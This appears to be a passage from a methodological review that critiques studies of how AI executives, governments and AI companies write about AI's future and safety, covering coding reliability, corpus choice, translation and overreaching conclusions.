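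The grammar supports Pérez-Urbina's reading. People are the subject, and they melt, add and arrange things on purpose. They also figure things out, which water can't do. Barkett has a point about "we", which credits the whole species and leaves out the companies and investors who decided to build these particular systems. "End up with" also supports Barkett's reading a little, since people often end up with things they never aimed for.

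Both analysts conclude that the passage makes AI look inevitable, although one finds human agency in it and the other finds almost none. The observation about agency therefore gives little support to that conclusion. They could have used plainer evidence from elsewhere in the essay, where Altman writes of superintelligence that "I'm confident we'll get there", and of the remaining technical problems that "we will solve" them.

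Both analysts also make mistakes that a second reader with the essay open would probably have caught. Barkett reads Altman's three-word history of the field, "deep learning worked", as a sign that Altman has removed all human choice from it. But in the next line Altman gives a 15-word version, which ends "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". Barkett also wrongly calls the three-word phrase a passive construction. Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, a page of notes on the essay, picks out the longer version and relates it to the need for bigger and more expensive supercomputers.

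Pérez-Urbina's mistake is more serious. Altman wrote "With these new abilities", and Pérez-Urbina inserts "AI" in square brackets before "abilities", then cites "AI abilities" as evidence that Altman portrays AI as having agency and people as passive. But in the paragraph before, Altman describes what people will soon be able to do with AI's help, so the new abilities are at least as likely to be people's as AI's.

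### What could have counted against "self-exemption"

Barkett treats self-exemption as the most revealing feature of the two essays, but presents a weak case for finding it in Altman's. Barkett says that both essays open with this move, and that Altman's version is his "single concession to risk", the admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". But that sentence is in the sixteenth of 20 paragraphs, and it isn't his only concession. Altman also warns that scarce AI could become something "wars get fought over" and discusses harm to jobs. He also doesn't disown prophecy in the sentence Barkett quotes. He admits a risk and moves on to the benefits, which Barkett elsewhere calls qualified acknowledgment, so Barkett seems to have counted one habit as two of the four operations.

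A better example comes immediately afterwards, when Altman says that nobody writing today could do justice to such a bright future, then in the next paragraph predicts a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics.

The case is stronger for Amodei's essay, and Barkett wasn't the only reader to make it. About a week after the essay came out, Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* said that he accuses other AI chiefs of grandiosity and then "goes pretty big himself". This is a contradiction only if he was objecting to big predictions. He complains about people who talk as if it were "their mission to single-handedly bring it about", and he warns that his own forecasts will be "radical as judged by most standards". Somebody can expect AI to end most disease without casting himself as the saviour. Still, he labelled the item "Avoid grandiosity", and a reader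 could fairly take that to cover enormous predictions.

A bigger problem is how Barkett treats contrary evidence. If Amodei had made his predictions without a preamble, Barkett could have called them prophecy. Amodei did include a cautious one, and Barkett writes that the move "does not escape this logic; it confirms it". Barkett treats Amodei's rare mentions of Anthropic as strategic restraint, but could have called frequent mentions promotion. When Amodei ends by hoping to play "some small role", Barkett says that the rest of the essay cancels the modesty. It's hard to think of an essay on this subject by the head of an AI company that Barkett would have read differently.

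Barkett proposes a way to distinguish self-exemption from ordinary hedging. Caution is genuine if it narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives, or still holds in the rest of the text. This is a good test. Barkett reports that Amodei's opening fails it completely, but I don't think it does, for at least three reasons. Amodei says he wants to avoid the baggage of science fiction, and he then leaves mind uploading out of his forecast. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of biological progress in one year. Near the end he writes, "I don't know if this world is realistic".

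Barkett could reasonably reply that these are small reductions in an enormous forecast, but then the test needs a threshold, which the analyst should set before reading. For example, the analyst could collect a dozen essays, some with cautious openings and some without, remove the openings, and ask people who haven't seen them to rate how bold and how certain the rest is. It would support Barkett if the essays with cautious openings were just as bold as the others, but if they were consistently more careful, the caution would look like ordinary hedging.

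### Whether the firms' position explains the likeness

The two studies disagree about whether the essays are alike. Barkett calls their ideological structure identical, but on Pérez-Urbina's measure Altman's essay is the most favourable to the doctrine in the corpus and Amodei's is one of the two examples of the benign type. Both findings can be right, because texts that differ in detail may still match under a broad enough description. But Barkett found the four operations by comparing these two essays, so we should expect them to fit both. Finding them in a third essay would be better evidence.

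Suppose the likeness is real. Two similar cases can show that one leader's personality isn't the whole explanation, and not much more, since Altman and Amodei have a great deal in common besides their firms' position. Amodei used to work at OpenAI, for example. Other explanations predict different things about texts that Barkett didn't examine:

| Explanation | Texts to compare | What it predicts |
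|---|---|---|
| The firms' position | Writing by the same people before they ran such firms, and by heads of firms in other positions | The four operations come and go with the position |
| Genre | Visionary essays by leaders in other industries, such as nuclear fusion | The operations turn up there too |
| Imitation | Dated drafts, and earlier essays the authors had read | The operations appear in one place first and then spread |
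| Shared beliefs | Essays by people who expect powerful AI soon but have no stake in a company | Independent believers write in the same way |
| Well-founded claims | Essays by informed outsiders, including opponents of the firms, before and after new evidence | Outsiders describe AI's prospects similarly, and everyone's wording shifts with the evidence |

Barkett considers imitation and coordination, but thinks them less plausible as a complete explanation because the essays share a structure as well as a style. A shared structure doesn't rule out genre as an explanation, since two sonnets by very different poets have the same structure because both are sonnets. Barkett also writes that the two firms produced this structure independently, but Altman's essay had been out for weeks when Amodei published his. Amodei thanks several people for reviewing drafts, and those drafts would help show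 whether the likeness predates Altman's essay.

Barkett doesn't ask whether the forecasts are accurate, so the possibility that the claims are well founded gets the least attention. If two doctors write similar notes about a patient with an obvious broken leg, the leg explains the similarity better than their position in the hospital does. Likewise, good evidence about AI could explain why both men write about its progress with such confidence, though it wouldn't explain everything in the essays, such as why they chose to mention their companies so rarely.

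In Pérez-Urbina's corpus, Altman's score rose sharply within two months, and Amodei's rose too, although both kept the same jobs. The scores don't measure Barkett's four operations, but they suggest that the occasion matters a lot even when the writer's job stays the same. Something close to qualified acknowledgment also appears in the texts by investors and by the head of Google. If that pattern is not just a result of how the texts were coded, at least one of the operations isn't special to OpenAI and Anthropic.

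Barkett restricts the structural claim to firms that combine certain features, including a strong emphasis on safety and a position at the technical frontier, and says that no other firm currently has this combination. The restriction makes the claim easier to defend, as Barkett believes, but mainly because it removes every case that could count against it. Studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as Barkett suggests, would test the claim only if someone specified beforehand which result would refute it.

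### Making disagreements like this easier to settle

Researchers have ordinary remedies for most of these problems. One is to define narrow codes in advance. A researcher could replace a single code for inevitability with separate codes for the arrival of powerful AI, its scientific benefits and its political results. The arrival code might apply to a sentence only if the writer presents AI as coming whatever people decide. Amodei's "seems inevitable" would probably count, but Altman's "I'm confident we'll get there" wouldn't, because he may simply expect people to choose to build it. The researcher can work out such rules on these two essays, but should test them on others.

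A second coder then applies the same rules without seeing the first coder's labels. Suppose coders A and B each go through 100 sentences. They both mark the same 10 sentences as presenting AI's arrival as certain and both leave the same 80 unmarked. A alone marks another six, and B alone marks another four. They agree on 90% of sentences, which sounds excellent. But A marked 16% of the sentences and B marked 14%, and two people marking at random at those rates would often agree as well:

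chance agreement = (0.16 × 0.14) + (0.84 × 0.86) = 0.745

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

Most of the agreement comes from sentences that neither coder marked. Kappa allows for this, so researchers should report it separately for each code, especially rare ones. Nobody can calculate kappa for Barkett and Pérez-Urbina, because Barkett didn't label individual sentences.

High agreement shows that people can apply a code consistently, but they may all be making the same mistake. Barkett and the Sherwood News journalist both noticed a gap between Amodei's modesty and his predictions, but their agreement doesn't settle what he meant by "grandiosity".

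The second coder also has to be free to disagree. A language model can do the job cheaply, but its instructions can bias the result. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a machine-written analysis of Amodei's essay of the same name, came from a prompt that told the model to "unmask the power relations" in the text. A model or a student given that instruction will almost certainly find some. A fairer prompt would give the coding rules, allow "none" as an answer and leave out what the researcher hopes to find.

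Comparison texts by outsiders work best if the coders don't know who wrote each text. This is difficult with two such famous essays, so a researcher might use less familiar texts by Altman and Amodei and mix in pieces of similar length by academics, officials and critics of the companies. Removing names and job titles would help, although a coder may still recognise an author's style.

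## Reading government AI strategies

Unlike an essay by a chief executive, a government's AI strategy is usually written by a committee. The same government may also publish several strategies, along with speeches and orders, so a researcher who wants to know how a country imagines AI has to decide which documents to count. Bareis and Katzenbach studied documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that the four governments give much the same account of why AI matters but want different things from it. Their finding about the shared account has held up better than their finding about the different goals.

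### Fourteen documents and three rounds of reading

Bareis and Katzenbach picked these countries because their strategies had attracted wide attention and their industries were among the leaders in AI. From each country they included any document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially labelled and published as an AI strategy, as long as it contained some policy measures. They made an exception for one American document from June 2021 because the Biden administration had just taken over.

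| Country | Documents |
|---|---|
| United States (5) | Report of a White House summit on AI for industry (2018); summaries of the National Defense Strategy (2018) and of the defence department's AI strategy (2019); executive order on AI leadership (2019); document on a task force for a national AI research resource (2021) |
| Germany (3) | High-Tech Strategy 2025 (2018); national AI strategy (2018); comments on an EU white paper on AI (2020) |
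| France (3) | Report by an expert group under Cédric Villani; speech by President Macron; "AI for Humanity" web page (all 2018) |
| China (3) | Next Generation AI Development Plan (2017); three-year action plan for the AI industry (2017); white paper on AI standards (2018) |

The corpus fits the rule only loosely. The National Defense Strategy covers American defence as a whole, the German comments respond to somebody else's plan, and the Obama administration's AI research plan of October 2016 is missing. These may be sensible choices, but another researcher applying the same rule would probably compile a different list.

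The reading had three rounds:

1. They read all the documents closely, regardless of country, and noted the main themes in how each one describes AI's present and future.
2. They grouped the themes into four building blocks, which they call inevitability, necessity, uncertainty and leadership.
3. They worked out how the blocks fit together into a narrative that leads up to each country's own vision.

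The article is mainly about how governments argue in these documents, and much less about the policies, funding and rules they announce. Bareis (2025) claims credit for the whole analysis in *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, a dissertation that includes the article. The article has no counts and no second coder, so readers have to judge it by its quotations.

### The story the four governments share

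In the shared story, AI is about to transform society whatever anyone does, a country that falls behind will lose prosperity and security, and leaders have to step in because nobody knows how things will turn out.

| | AI is inevitable | AI is necessary | The outcome is uncertain, so we must lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI "will profoundly change human society and life" | "a new focus of international competition" | "We must strengthen organizational leadership" |
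| United States | "on the verge of new technological revolutions" | without AI, "a decline in our prosperity and standard of living" | success needs "the combined efforts of industry, academia, and government" |
| France | "it is happening today" | "vital to take advantage of our economy's comparative advantages" | "you can count on me" (Macron) |
| Germany | no quotation | "the fast beat the slow" | "shaping the structural changes driven by digitalisation" |

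According to Bareis and Katzenbach, governments make AI look inevitable by presenting it either as a break with everything that came before or as the next in a line of great achievements. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, took the second approach when he reminded the summit that American oil had fuelled the world's industries and American medicine had conquered diseases. Bareis and Katzenbach connect this to the "technological sublime", the awe that people once felt towards nature and came to feel towards railways in the nineteenth century. They argue that someone in awe of a technology tends to forget that people decide what to do with it.

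This step has the weakest evidence of the three. No German quotation supports it, and the other quotations support it less than they seem to. Trump said that the new technologies "could improve" nearly every aspect of life. Kratsios ended the passage about oil and medicine by saying that "we can take hold of the future and make it our own", which is a claim to be in control. Macron said that the revolution was happening today, but soon added that "we have to choose". All three men expected AI to change a great deal, but none told his audience that there was nothing to decide.

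The quotations support the claim about necessity much better. All four governments tie AI to competition, and the American defence department lists the consequences of failing to adopt AI, including weaker alliances and lost markets.

But the article quotes only nine of the 14 documents, and every Chinese quotation comes from the 2017 plan. Readers can't tell whether the other five documents follow the same sequence.

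### Whether "inevitable" contradicts "we must lead"

Bareis and Katzenbach call the story's final turn to leadership a "somewhat inconsistent departure". The story begins by presenting AI as a force of history that sweeps over societies, which makes it hard to see what a president could do about it. They explain the turn by its usefulness to politicians. An uncertain future gives leaders something to rescue people from, and makes it easier to demand commitment and justify unpopular decisions.

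That may be right, but the governments weren't necessarily inconsistent. A government can call AI's arrival inevitable and still try to shape its effects. In 2018 Germany couldn't have stopped American and Chinese companies from developing AI, but it could decide how its own factories would use it. Amodei's essay also separates AI's arrival from its political results.

The claim that AI is inevitable is more questionable when the American or Chinese government makes it, because whether AI arrives, and how fast, depends a good deal on what those two governments and their companies do. An American official who calls AI unstoppable is partly predicting American behaviour. Bareis and Katzenbach treat the four countries alike and so miss this difference. A researcher could account for it by recording, for each claim that AI is inevitable, whether the government making it could do anything to prevent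 it.

It is also unclear how much of the story is specific to AI, since anyone who writes a strategy has to argue that something important is coming and that the government can do something about it. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that their scheme might also fit nanotechnology, quantum computing and bioengineering, but leave this for others to check. If it also fit strategies for flood defence or pensions, the scheme would describe government strategies in general.

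### Four national visions

The second finding concerns what each government wants AI for.

- **Germany** wants AI mainly for manufacturing, under the brand "AI made in Germany". It combines this with ethical aims such as "freedom of action and self-determination for each and every citizen".
- **France** presents AI as a humanist project for health care, clean transport and areas with too few doctors. Macron invoked Descartes and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control.
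- **The United States** under Trump treated AI as a patriotic and free-market cause. It would "empower the American worker", and the government would help by removing barriers to innovation.
- **China** wants AI to keep social order. The authors of the 2017 plan expect it to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain stability.

Bareis and Katzenbach attribute these differences to the countries' cultures, politics and economies. But the four visions also come from different occasions. Much of the American one comes from an industry summit, where officials would naturally talk about workers and free markets. Much of the French one comes from a president's speech at the Collège de France, a famous research institution where a reference to Descartes suits the setting. The Chinese one comes from a plan written to direct officials. If Bareis and Katzenbach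 had relied on the Pentagon's AI strategy for the American vision, it would have been largely about defence and allies.

Audience probably doesn't explain every difference between the strategies. It is hard to imagine an American or German government publishing a plan to track citizens' psychology for the sake of stability, whoever its readers were. The evidence for a contrast between France and Germany is much weaker.

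### Several visions in one country

In *The global AI race*, an interview by HIIG (a Berlin institute for internet research) from an earlier stage of the project, Katzenbach said that use of the term "AI" varied within countries as well as between them. Later work suggests that visions of AI also vary in both ways.

Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed 40 experts instead of reading government AI strategies. The experts came from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in three countries, and each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers coded the interviews for much the same features that Richter recommends recording, and they report three dominant visions in each country.

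| Country | Dominant visions in the interviews |
|---|---|
| Germany | Winning digital sovereignty in a global race through well-regulated innovation; AI as a tool under human control; cooperation across sectors and borders to stay competitive |
| United States | Winning a race for global dominance; AI as the key technology of the future, with companies at the centre of regulating it; AI as a tool for which people are responsible |
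| China | AI as a trustworthy solution to social problems; China as an AI superpower that stumbles; a tech culture whose hunt for quick returns does long-term harm |

Some interviewees in all three countries talk about a race and a fear of being left behind, which supports the 2021 finding about necessity. The interviews are also strong evidence against the idea that a nation has one vision. Academics and campaign groups in Germany and the United States describe AI as a tool, so their views are closer to each other's than to those of people in their own countries who talk about a race. In China, the first vision resembles the one in the 2017 plan, but several interviewees doubted that the government's approach would produce real breakthroughs.

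The interviews also have weaknesses. The researchers found interviewees partly through their networks and through other interviewees. They interviewed no journalists or campaign groups from China, so the Chinese sample lacks some of the people most likely to disagree with the state. The third Chinese "vision" is a complaint about the present. And a government can have one vision even if the country has several, so Bareis and Katzenbach may have read their documents correctly and been wrong only to call that vision national.

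A single government can describe AI in two different ways at once. Bareis later studied what states say about autonomous weapons at the United Nations, where German diplomats proposed in April 2018 that a weapon should count as autonomous only if it could "learn and develop self-awareness". Seven months later, the German government published a national AI strategy about factories, small firms and parking spaces.

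Bareis now thinks "imaginary" doesn't capture how governments use visions of the future, and that researchers also need the concept of hype, meaning bold promises that attract attention and narrow people's choices. Hype fits cases where a government says whatever suits the occasion. But calling something hype implies the technology will fall short, and Bareis supports that claim partly with ChatGPT's failures at simple counting and arithmetic, which quickly became dated evidence.

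### Shared visions across countries

In *The political imaginary of National AI Strategies* (2022), Paltieli reads the strategies of several democratic governments as political texts and argues that they share a vision of a future "AI democracy", in which AI helps democracies overcome some of their difficulties. Citizens would control their personal data, but the government would expect them to share it for the common good. Paltieli calls this a vision of collective sovereignty over data.

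Three of the four countries in Bareis and Katzenbach's 2021 study are democracies, and the study found three different visions among them. This result and Paltieli's can both be right, because Paltieli asks what role citizens play, while Bareis and Katzenbach mostly ask which industries and values AI should serve. The number of visions a researcher finds depends on the question and on how broad the categories are.

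The findings also depend on which countries the researcher compares. *The future vision(s) of AI health in the Nordics*, a study of the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish strategies, identifies one common vision of AI in health care, with some variation in how governments justify it. The four countries are similar and the study covers only one policy area, so a common vision is less surprising than it would be for China and France.

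*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) is the largest of the close readings. The researchers collected 28 strategies from the European Economic Area and kept 22, from 21 countries, after dropping those that covered only one sector or group. The documents date from September 2017 to February 2020 and total 1,068 pages. One of the three researchers also sat on three drafting committees for six months, and the team interviewed three people who had helped write strategies.

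They found three recurring narratives, though their strength varied by country. Governments attach values such as fairness to AI, tie it to national identity and everyday life, and contrast hope with fear so that action seems urgent. The Belgian government, for example, writes that "We live in exciting times" and soon afterwards that "we are at risk of falling behind".

This is evidence of the shared story in many more countries. Bucher and colleagues also find that governments often describe AI as an accelerating tide or an unavoidable transformation. That finding is better evidence for the inevitability step than anything in the 2021 article.

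Bucher and colleagues' treatment of national pride complicates the second finding. Bareis and Katzenbach see "AI made in Germany" as part of what makes the German vision German, but Bucher and colleagues treat the slogan as an example of the national pride many governments express. The Czech government points out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot", and the Finnish government wants to be a frontrunner. Some of what looks like a distinct national vision may be standard language that governments adapt to their own country.

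However, the 22 strategies aren't independent evidence, and copying is enough to explain much of their similarity. In December 2018 the European Commission asked every member state to have a strategy by mid-2019, and governments learn from each other's documents. For example, Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) reviews British, Danish, French and Singaporean policy to find good practices for the Netherlands, which was preparing an AI strategy for its diplomats.

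Bucher and colleagues checked their reading with VADER, a program that uses a list of words to score sentences as positive or negative. Most sentences scored as neutral or positive, with some negative ones in most documents. The Austrian and Icelandic strategies were more negative than most. VADER was designed for social media, so researchers should interpret its scores for policy documents with care. For example, they should check whether it treats "intelligence" as a positive word. If it does, every mention of artificial intelligence would make a sentence score as more positive.

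Their evidence also doesn't establish their main concept, "entrainment", which they define as a process in which engaging with a text brings people's emotions and thoughts into line. That is an effect on readers, and they say that they didn't measure readers' feelings. They have shown only that the strategies contain appeals to fear, hope and pride.

The broadest comparison of more recent strategies is Spill's *How countries write their AI futures*, in which co-founders of a platform that catalogues AI strategies analyse the current flagship strategies of 56 countries. They find that countries combine different answers to two separate questions: how to govern AI and what to use it for. They reject the familiar idea that the world has three models of AI governance. This supports Bareis and Katzenbach's view that governments differ in what they want, but it also suggests that their sample of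 four countries was too small to show how governments differ.

### The claim of lock-in

Bareis and Katzenbach's boldest claim in the 2021 article is that governments help to bring their visions about by putting money and rules behind them. Projects, infrastructure and organisations then grow up along the chosen path, which makes it hard to leave. Bareis and Katzenbach call this lock-in. Politicians' own promises can lock them in too.

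The claim is stronger in the article's abstract than in its body. According to the abstract, governments "yield a performative lock-in function". In the body, path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road", and visions meet resistance, patent disputes and the fall of governments. The more cautious version in the body is the better one to cite.

The article gives little support to either version. Lock-in would show in budgets, laws and institutions over several years, but Bareis and Katzenbach chose not to focus on funding and policy, and they give no spending figures. They also note that governments revise and sometimes abandon their strategies, as happened in the United States after the 2016 election. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis that needs other kinds of evidence.

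There is some evidence that governments want to commit themselves to acting. A policy adviser told Bucher and colleagues that one aim of a strategy was "creating something like a political mandate for action". But many governments with a mandate have done little with it.

### Comparing guidelines, a law and a code

The European Union has a vision of its own, or perhaps several. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared three documents: the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, the AI Act of 2024, and the voluntary code of practice of 2025 for companies that make general-purpose AI models. They coded each for eight things:

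- the future it presents as desirable
- geopolitics
- the values that justify action
- who is responsible
- whether AI is a problem or a solution
- the policy areas involved
- the risks
- what AI is supposed to do

They conclude that all three documents rest on technosolutionism, their term for the solutionism that Morozov criticised. They also see a gradual change. The experts of 2019 wanted continuing ethical debate and attention to the environment, whereas in the code, trust in AI comes from model reports, audits and risk thresholds, and the companies do much of their own governing.

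Readers can verify that the guidelines and the code differ, but the difference may have little to do with time. In any year, a code that helps companies comply with a law will contain more technical procedures than a set of ethics guidelines, which will concentrate on ethics. Oleart and Flores Moleón concede that the three documents are "not exactly equivalent", yet they still describe them as stages of one trajectory. Pérez-Urbina had the same problem with pairs of texts by the same executive.

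Even less evidence supports the comparison in the title. The corpus contains nothing written in Silicon Valley, so it can't show that Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley's way of thinking. Oleart and Flores Moleón cite other research that documents heavy lobbying, which makes influence plausible. But the AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright, which is very different from a technical fix.

They also make two judgements that don't follow from the eight codes. They call the EU's talk of "human-centric" AI "political bullshit", by which they mean talk that avoids hard trade-offs, and they describe AGI as a "longstanding myth".

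Still, they suggest that the shared story has lasted. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of 2025, the Commission describes an AI race in which Europe risks falling behind, and expects the next models to bring "a leap in capabilities" towards AGI. The American plan of the same year also opens by describing a race. The necessity step has survived changes of government and technology on both sides of the Atlantic, at least in these two documents.

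### What an official document can stand for

An official strategy is good evidence of what a government was willing to publish on a particular date, but much weaker evidence of what the country wants. *Missing Persons*, a study of 68 nations and the EU, found that 43 of them had a national AI strategy by October 2022, but only 18 nations had tried to engage their citizens in making one. Sometimes very few people set the vision. One adviser whom Bucher and colleagues interviewed recalled a country where "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric".

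Expert reports need particular care because a government can commission one without adopting its recommendations. Israel's prime minister launched an expert initiative in 2018, and the experts recommended a new AI directorate in the prime minister's office and 10 billion shekels for research over five years. Officials from the finance ministry and other public bodies objected, and a later committee produced a more modest programme. A researcher who read only the experts' report would have described a national vision that the state never adopted. The Villani report in the 2021 corpus is also advice to a government, so a researcher should check which parts France adopted before treating it as French policy.

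Speeches, reports and plans differ in who writes them, who reads them and what they commit anyone to. Mixing them makes a corpus richer and works well for studying one country, but in a comparison between countries it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the country or the type of document. The simplest remedy is to compare plans with plans and speeches with speeches. A researcher with a mixed corpus can at least record each document's type and check whether the national differences remain within each type. The 2021 corpus is too small for that, since its only separate speech is Macron's.

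Translation is another difficulty, because these studies depend on tone and word choice. Bucher and colleagues used online tools to translate the strategies of Cyprus, France, Italy and Latvia. Two of the researchers checked each translation for passages that seemed odd or incomplete and found one error, a wrong abbreviation for AI. This check can miss translations that read smoothly but are wrong, or that make a dry sentence sound emotional. Having a native speaker compare even 20 of the quoted passages with the originals would have been more informative.

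The Chinese plan shows how a translation can mislead. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the government's call to carry out the plan "with a spirit of hammering nails" as evidence that it wants strong leadership on AI. The phrase sounds unusually determined in English, but it is a stock slogan of Xi Jinping's that officials attach to all kinds of policies. "Intelligentization", which sounds sinister in English, translates an ordinary Chinese word for making things smart. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng handle one such word better, printing the Chinese term beside the English when their interviewees call China's tech culture restless, so that a reader who knows Chinese can dispute the translation.

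## Reading AI companies' public statements

Researchers have more reason to be suspicious of AI companies' statements about the dangers of AI than of a government strategy, because the companies sell the products they are writing about. Four recent studies of such statements broadly agree that talk of safety helps the companies look like the right people to be in charge of it. The studies are fairly convincing about what the companies write but much less convincing about why, because a company that was truly afraid of its own technology might write almost the same things.

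### Four studies and their texts

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, cover the most companies. They collected 75 documents, mostly company news and opinion pieces, from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and started from the top 25 results. Two of the researchers independently tested their codes on random batches of documents and revised them, and one then coded everything. The researchers don't report how often the two agreed.

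Research on AI companies' public statements finds that the companies say they share responsibility for safety with users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who would be accountable if harm occurred. The companies describe many urgent risks, including existential ones, and present their own testing, monitoring and gradual releases as the way to manage them.

In *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) study almost ten years of OpenAI's public writing. They collected 424 articles from the company's website, written for a general audience, and 30 research publications for an academic one. They counted words with software and read the passages that mention ethics. They report that "safety" and "risk" dominate OpenAI's writing and that "ethics" hardly appears.

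In a short conference paper, *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) analysed 44 texts by and about OpenAI. They conclude that its leaders want the company to be the creator and gatekeeper of AGI. In their account, the leaders draw on American anxieties about China and superintelligence, treat AGI as inevitable, and present OpenAI as the solution.

The smallest corpus is in a master's dissertation. Molina Avila (2025), in *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, analysed eight texts: Altman's testimony to a US Senate hearing in May 2023, two interviews, and five pages from the safety section of OpenAI's website. The method is the linguist Ruth Wodak's discourse-historical approach, a form of critical discourse analysis (CDA) that brings in the history behind a text. The analyst asks five questions:

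- How does the speaker name people, things and events?
- What qualities does the speaker give them?
- What arguments does the speaker use?
- From whose perspective does the speaker talk?
- Does the speaker strengthen or soften the statement?

Molina Avila concludes that OpenAI emphasises future existential threats and plays down the harm AI does now.

### From one company's wording to a verdict

In October 2024 Anthropic published advice to governments on regulating AI. Rules "should be as surgical as possible", it wrote, and must not impose burdens that are "unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand". De and colleagues use this passage several times, so a reader can follow how their interpretation develops:

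1. They quote the wording.
2. They group it under the theme "Governance, Oversight, and Control".
3. They summarise the theme by writing that companies advocate surgical oversight that "minimizes external constraints while preserving innovation".
4. In their discussion, the passage becomes an example of "resistance to regulatory constraints", and they paraphrase it as a wish for rules that don't burden companies.
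5. They conclude that corporate communication narrows "the space for accountability".

Only the first two steps describe the text. Anthropic clearly asks for narrow rules, but a narrow rule can be strict, for example if it bans one dangerous practice outright, so "minimizes" goes beyond the text. The fourth step drops the word "unnecessary", which turns an objection to pointless burdens into an objection to burdens in general. "Resistance" is also an explanatory claim about what the company is trying to do. The conclusion is a claim about effects, which nothing in the corpus could support.

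The rest of Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* makes "resistance" harder to defend. The company urges governments to act within eighteen months. It wants the law to require AI companies to publish safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them, and it concedes that outsiders currently cannot check whether any company follows its own policy. De and colleagues report the call for prompt action and enforceable transparency rules among their findings, but they don't weigh it in reaching their conclusion.

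The same document contains stronger support for the verdict than the word "surgical". Anthropic presents policies like its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how capable a model is, as a "prototype" for regulation, and suggests that regulators might leave the details to companies. A company gains authority when its own rules become the model for the law, whatever its motives.

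Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, uses the word "surgical" for the opposite purpose, to protect regulation. It calls for "surgical" federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override some state laws but leave states free to regulate child safety and consumer protection. A researcher who gave every request for surgical policy the same code would group the two passages together, so the code needs to record what the writer wants to limit.

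### Whether the companies really leave accountability unclear

De and colleagues' central finding on accountability is hard to reconcile with a document in their own corpus, Google's white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. They quote repeatedly from the paper, which has a whole chapter on legal liability. Google writes in it that people or organisations must be "ultimately responsible" for AI systems within their design or control. It opposes legal personhood for machines, partly because personhood would help bad actors avoid liability.

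Google is also fairly clear about how much liability it wants. It thinks existing contract, tort and consumer law is enough in most cases. It argues against holding everyone involved in making an AI system liable without proof of fault, and suggests that caps on liability are worth considering in some sectors. This is a definite position on accountability, and a convenient one for a company that makes AI. Critics could reasonably call it too lenient, but not unclear. Other documents may still be unclear, since De and colleagues don't report how many of the 75 address liability at all.

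They also quote Google's view that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases, but leave out the end of Google's sentence, "within the boundaries already set by sector-specific regulation".

The white paper is also old. Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI* covered it in early 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. De and colleagues set no date limit on documents, so they present this one as evidence of how Google talks about generative AI. Google may still hold the same views, but somebody would have to check. Anyone who collects texts through a search engine should record their dates and check whether the findings hold without the oldest ones.

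### What counting words can and cannot show

Wilfley and colleagues' numbers are easier to check. In 2024, OpenAI's web articles contained "safe" or "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" or a related word seven times. That is about 98 mentions of safety for each mention of ethics, and no reasonable change in method would make ethics the more common term. The web article that mentions ethics most is about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

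The growth in use of the word "safety" is less certain, because Wilfley and colleagues report its total count for each year. If OpenAI published twice as much in 2024 as in an earlier year, the counts for most words would rise even if their rate of use stayed the same. Dividing each count by the number of words published that year would correct for this.

Their comparison of audiences has a similar weakness. Wilfley and colleagues infer that OpenAI uses the word "ethics" mainly when it addresses academics, because only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) mention ethics, against 31 of the 180 publications (17.2%). But research papers are usually much longer than web articles, so they are more likely to include any given word. If a writer used "ethics" at random, on average once in every 50,000 words, whoever the audience was, the word would appear in about 2% of their 1,000-word articles and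 about 18% of their 10,000-word papers. The lengths are invented, but the example shows that length alone could produce a similar gap.

Wilfley and colleagues handle changes of meaning well. Use of the word "policy" peaked in 2017 and 2018 and rose again in 2023. By reading the neighbouring words, they found that the early mentions were mostly technical and the later ones mostly about governance. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action.

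They conclude that OpenAI engages in significant "ethics washing", which they describe as treating ethics as an asset for the company's reputation when it ought to be a binding constraint. Their own finding that OpenAI hardly ever mentions ethics weakens this conclusion, because a company gains little reputation from a word it rarely uses. Their best evidence is that only seven of the 52 research articles OpenAI tagged "ethics and safety" use "ethics" in the body. But an article on bias or child protection can deal with an ethical problem without using the word.

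They might argue, possibly correctly, that "safety" now serves the purpose "ethics" used to serve. But washing means using talk to cover for missing action, and they collected no evidence about action. They leave the comparison with OpenAI's technical practices to future research, and they should have waited for it before drawing their conclusion.

### Codes that already contain the verdict

Molina Avila applied the code "Undermining risks" to 26 passages in seven of the eight texts. To decide that a speaker undermines a risk, a coder needs to know how large the risk is, and can't determine that from the transcript of a Senate hearing. Altman told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks", which Molina Avila reads as minimising present harm. Using a neutral code, a coder would record only that Altman said the benefits were greater than the risks.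 Judging whether he was right would require other evidence.

The code table also has no code for present harms, although it has one for future scenarios, with 54 passages. The counts therefore can't answer the research question, which is how far OpenAI obscures present harms by emphasising future threats.

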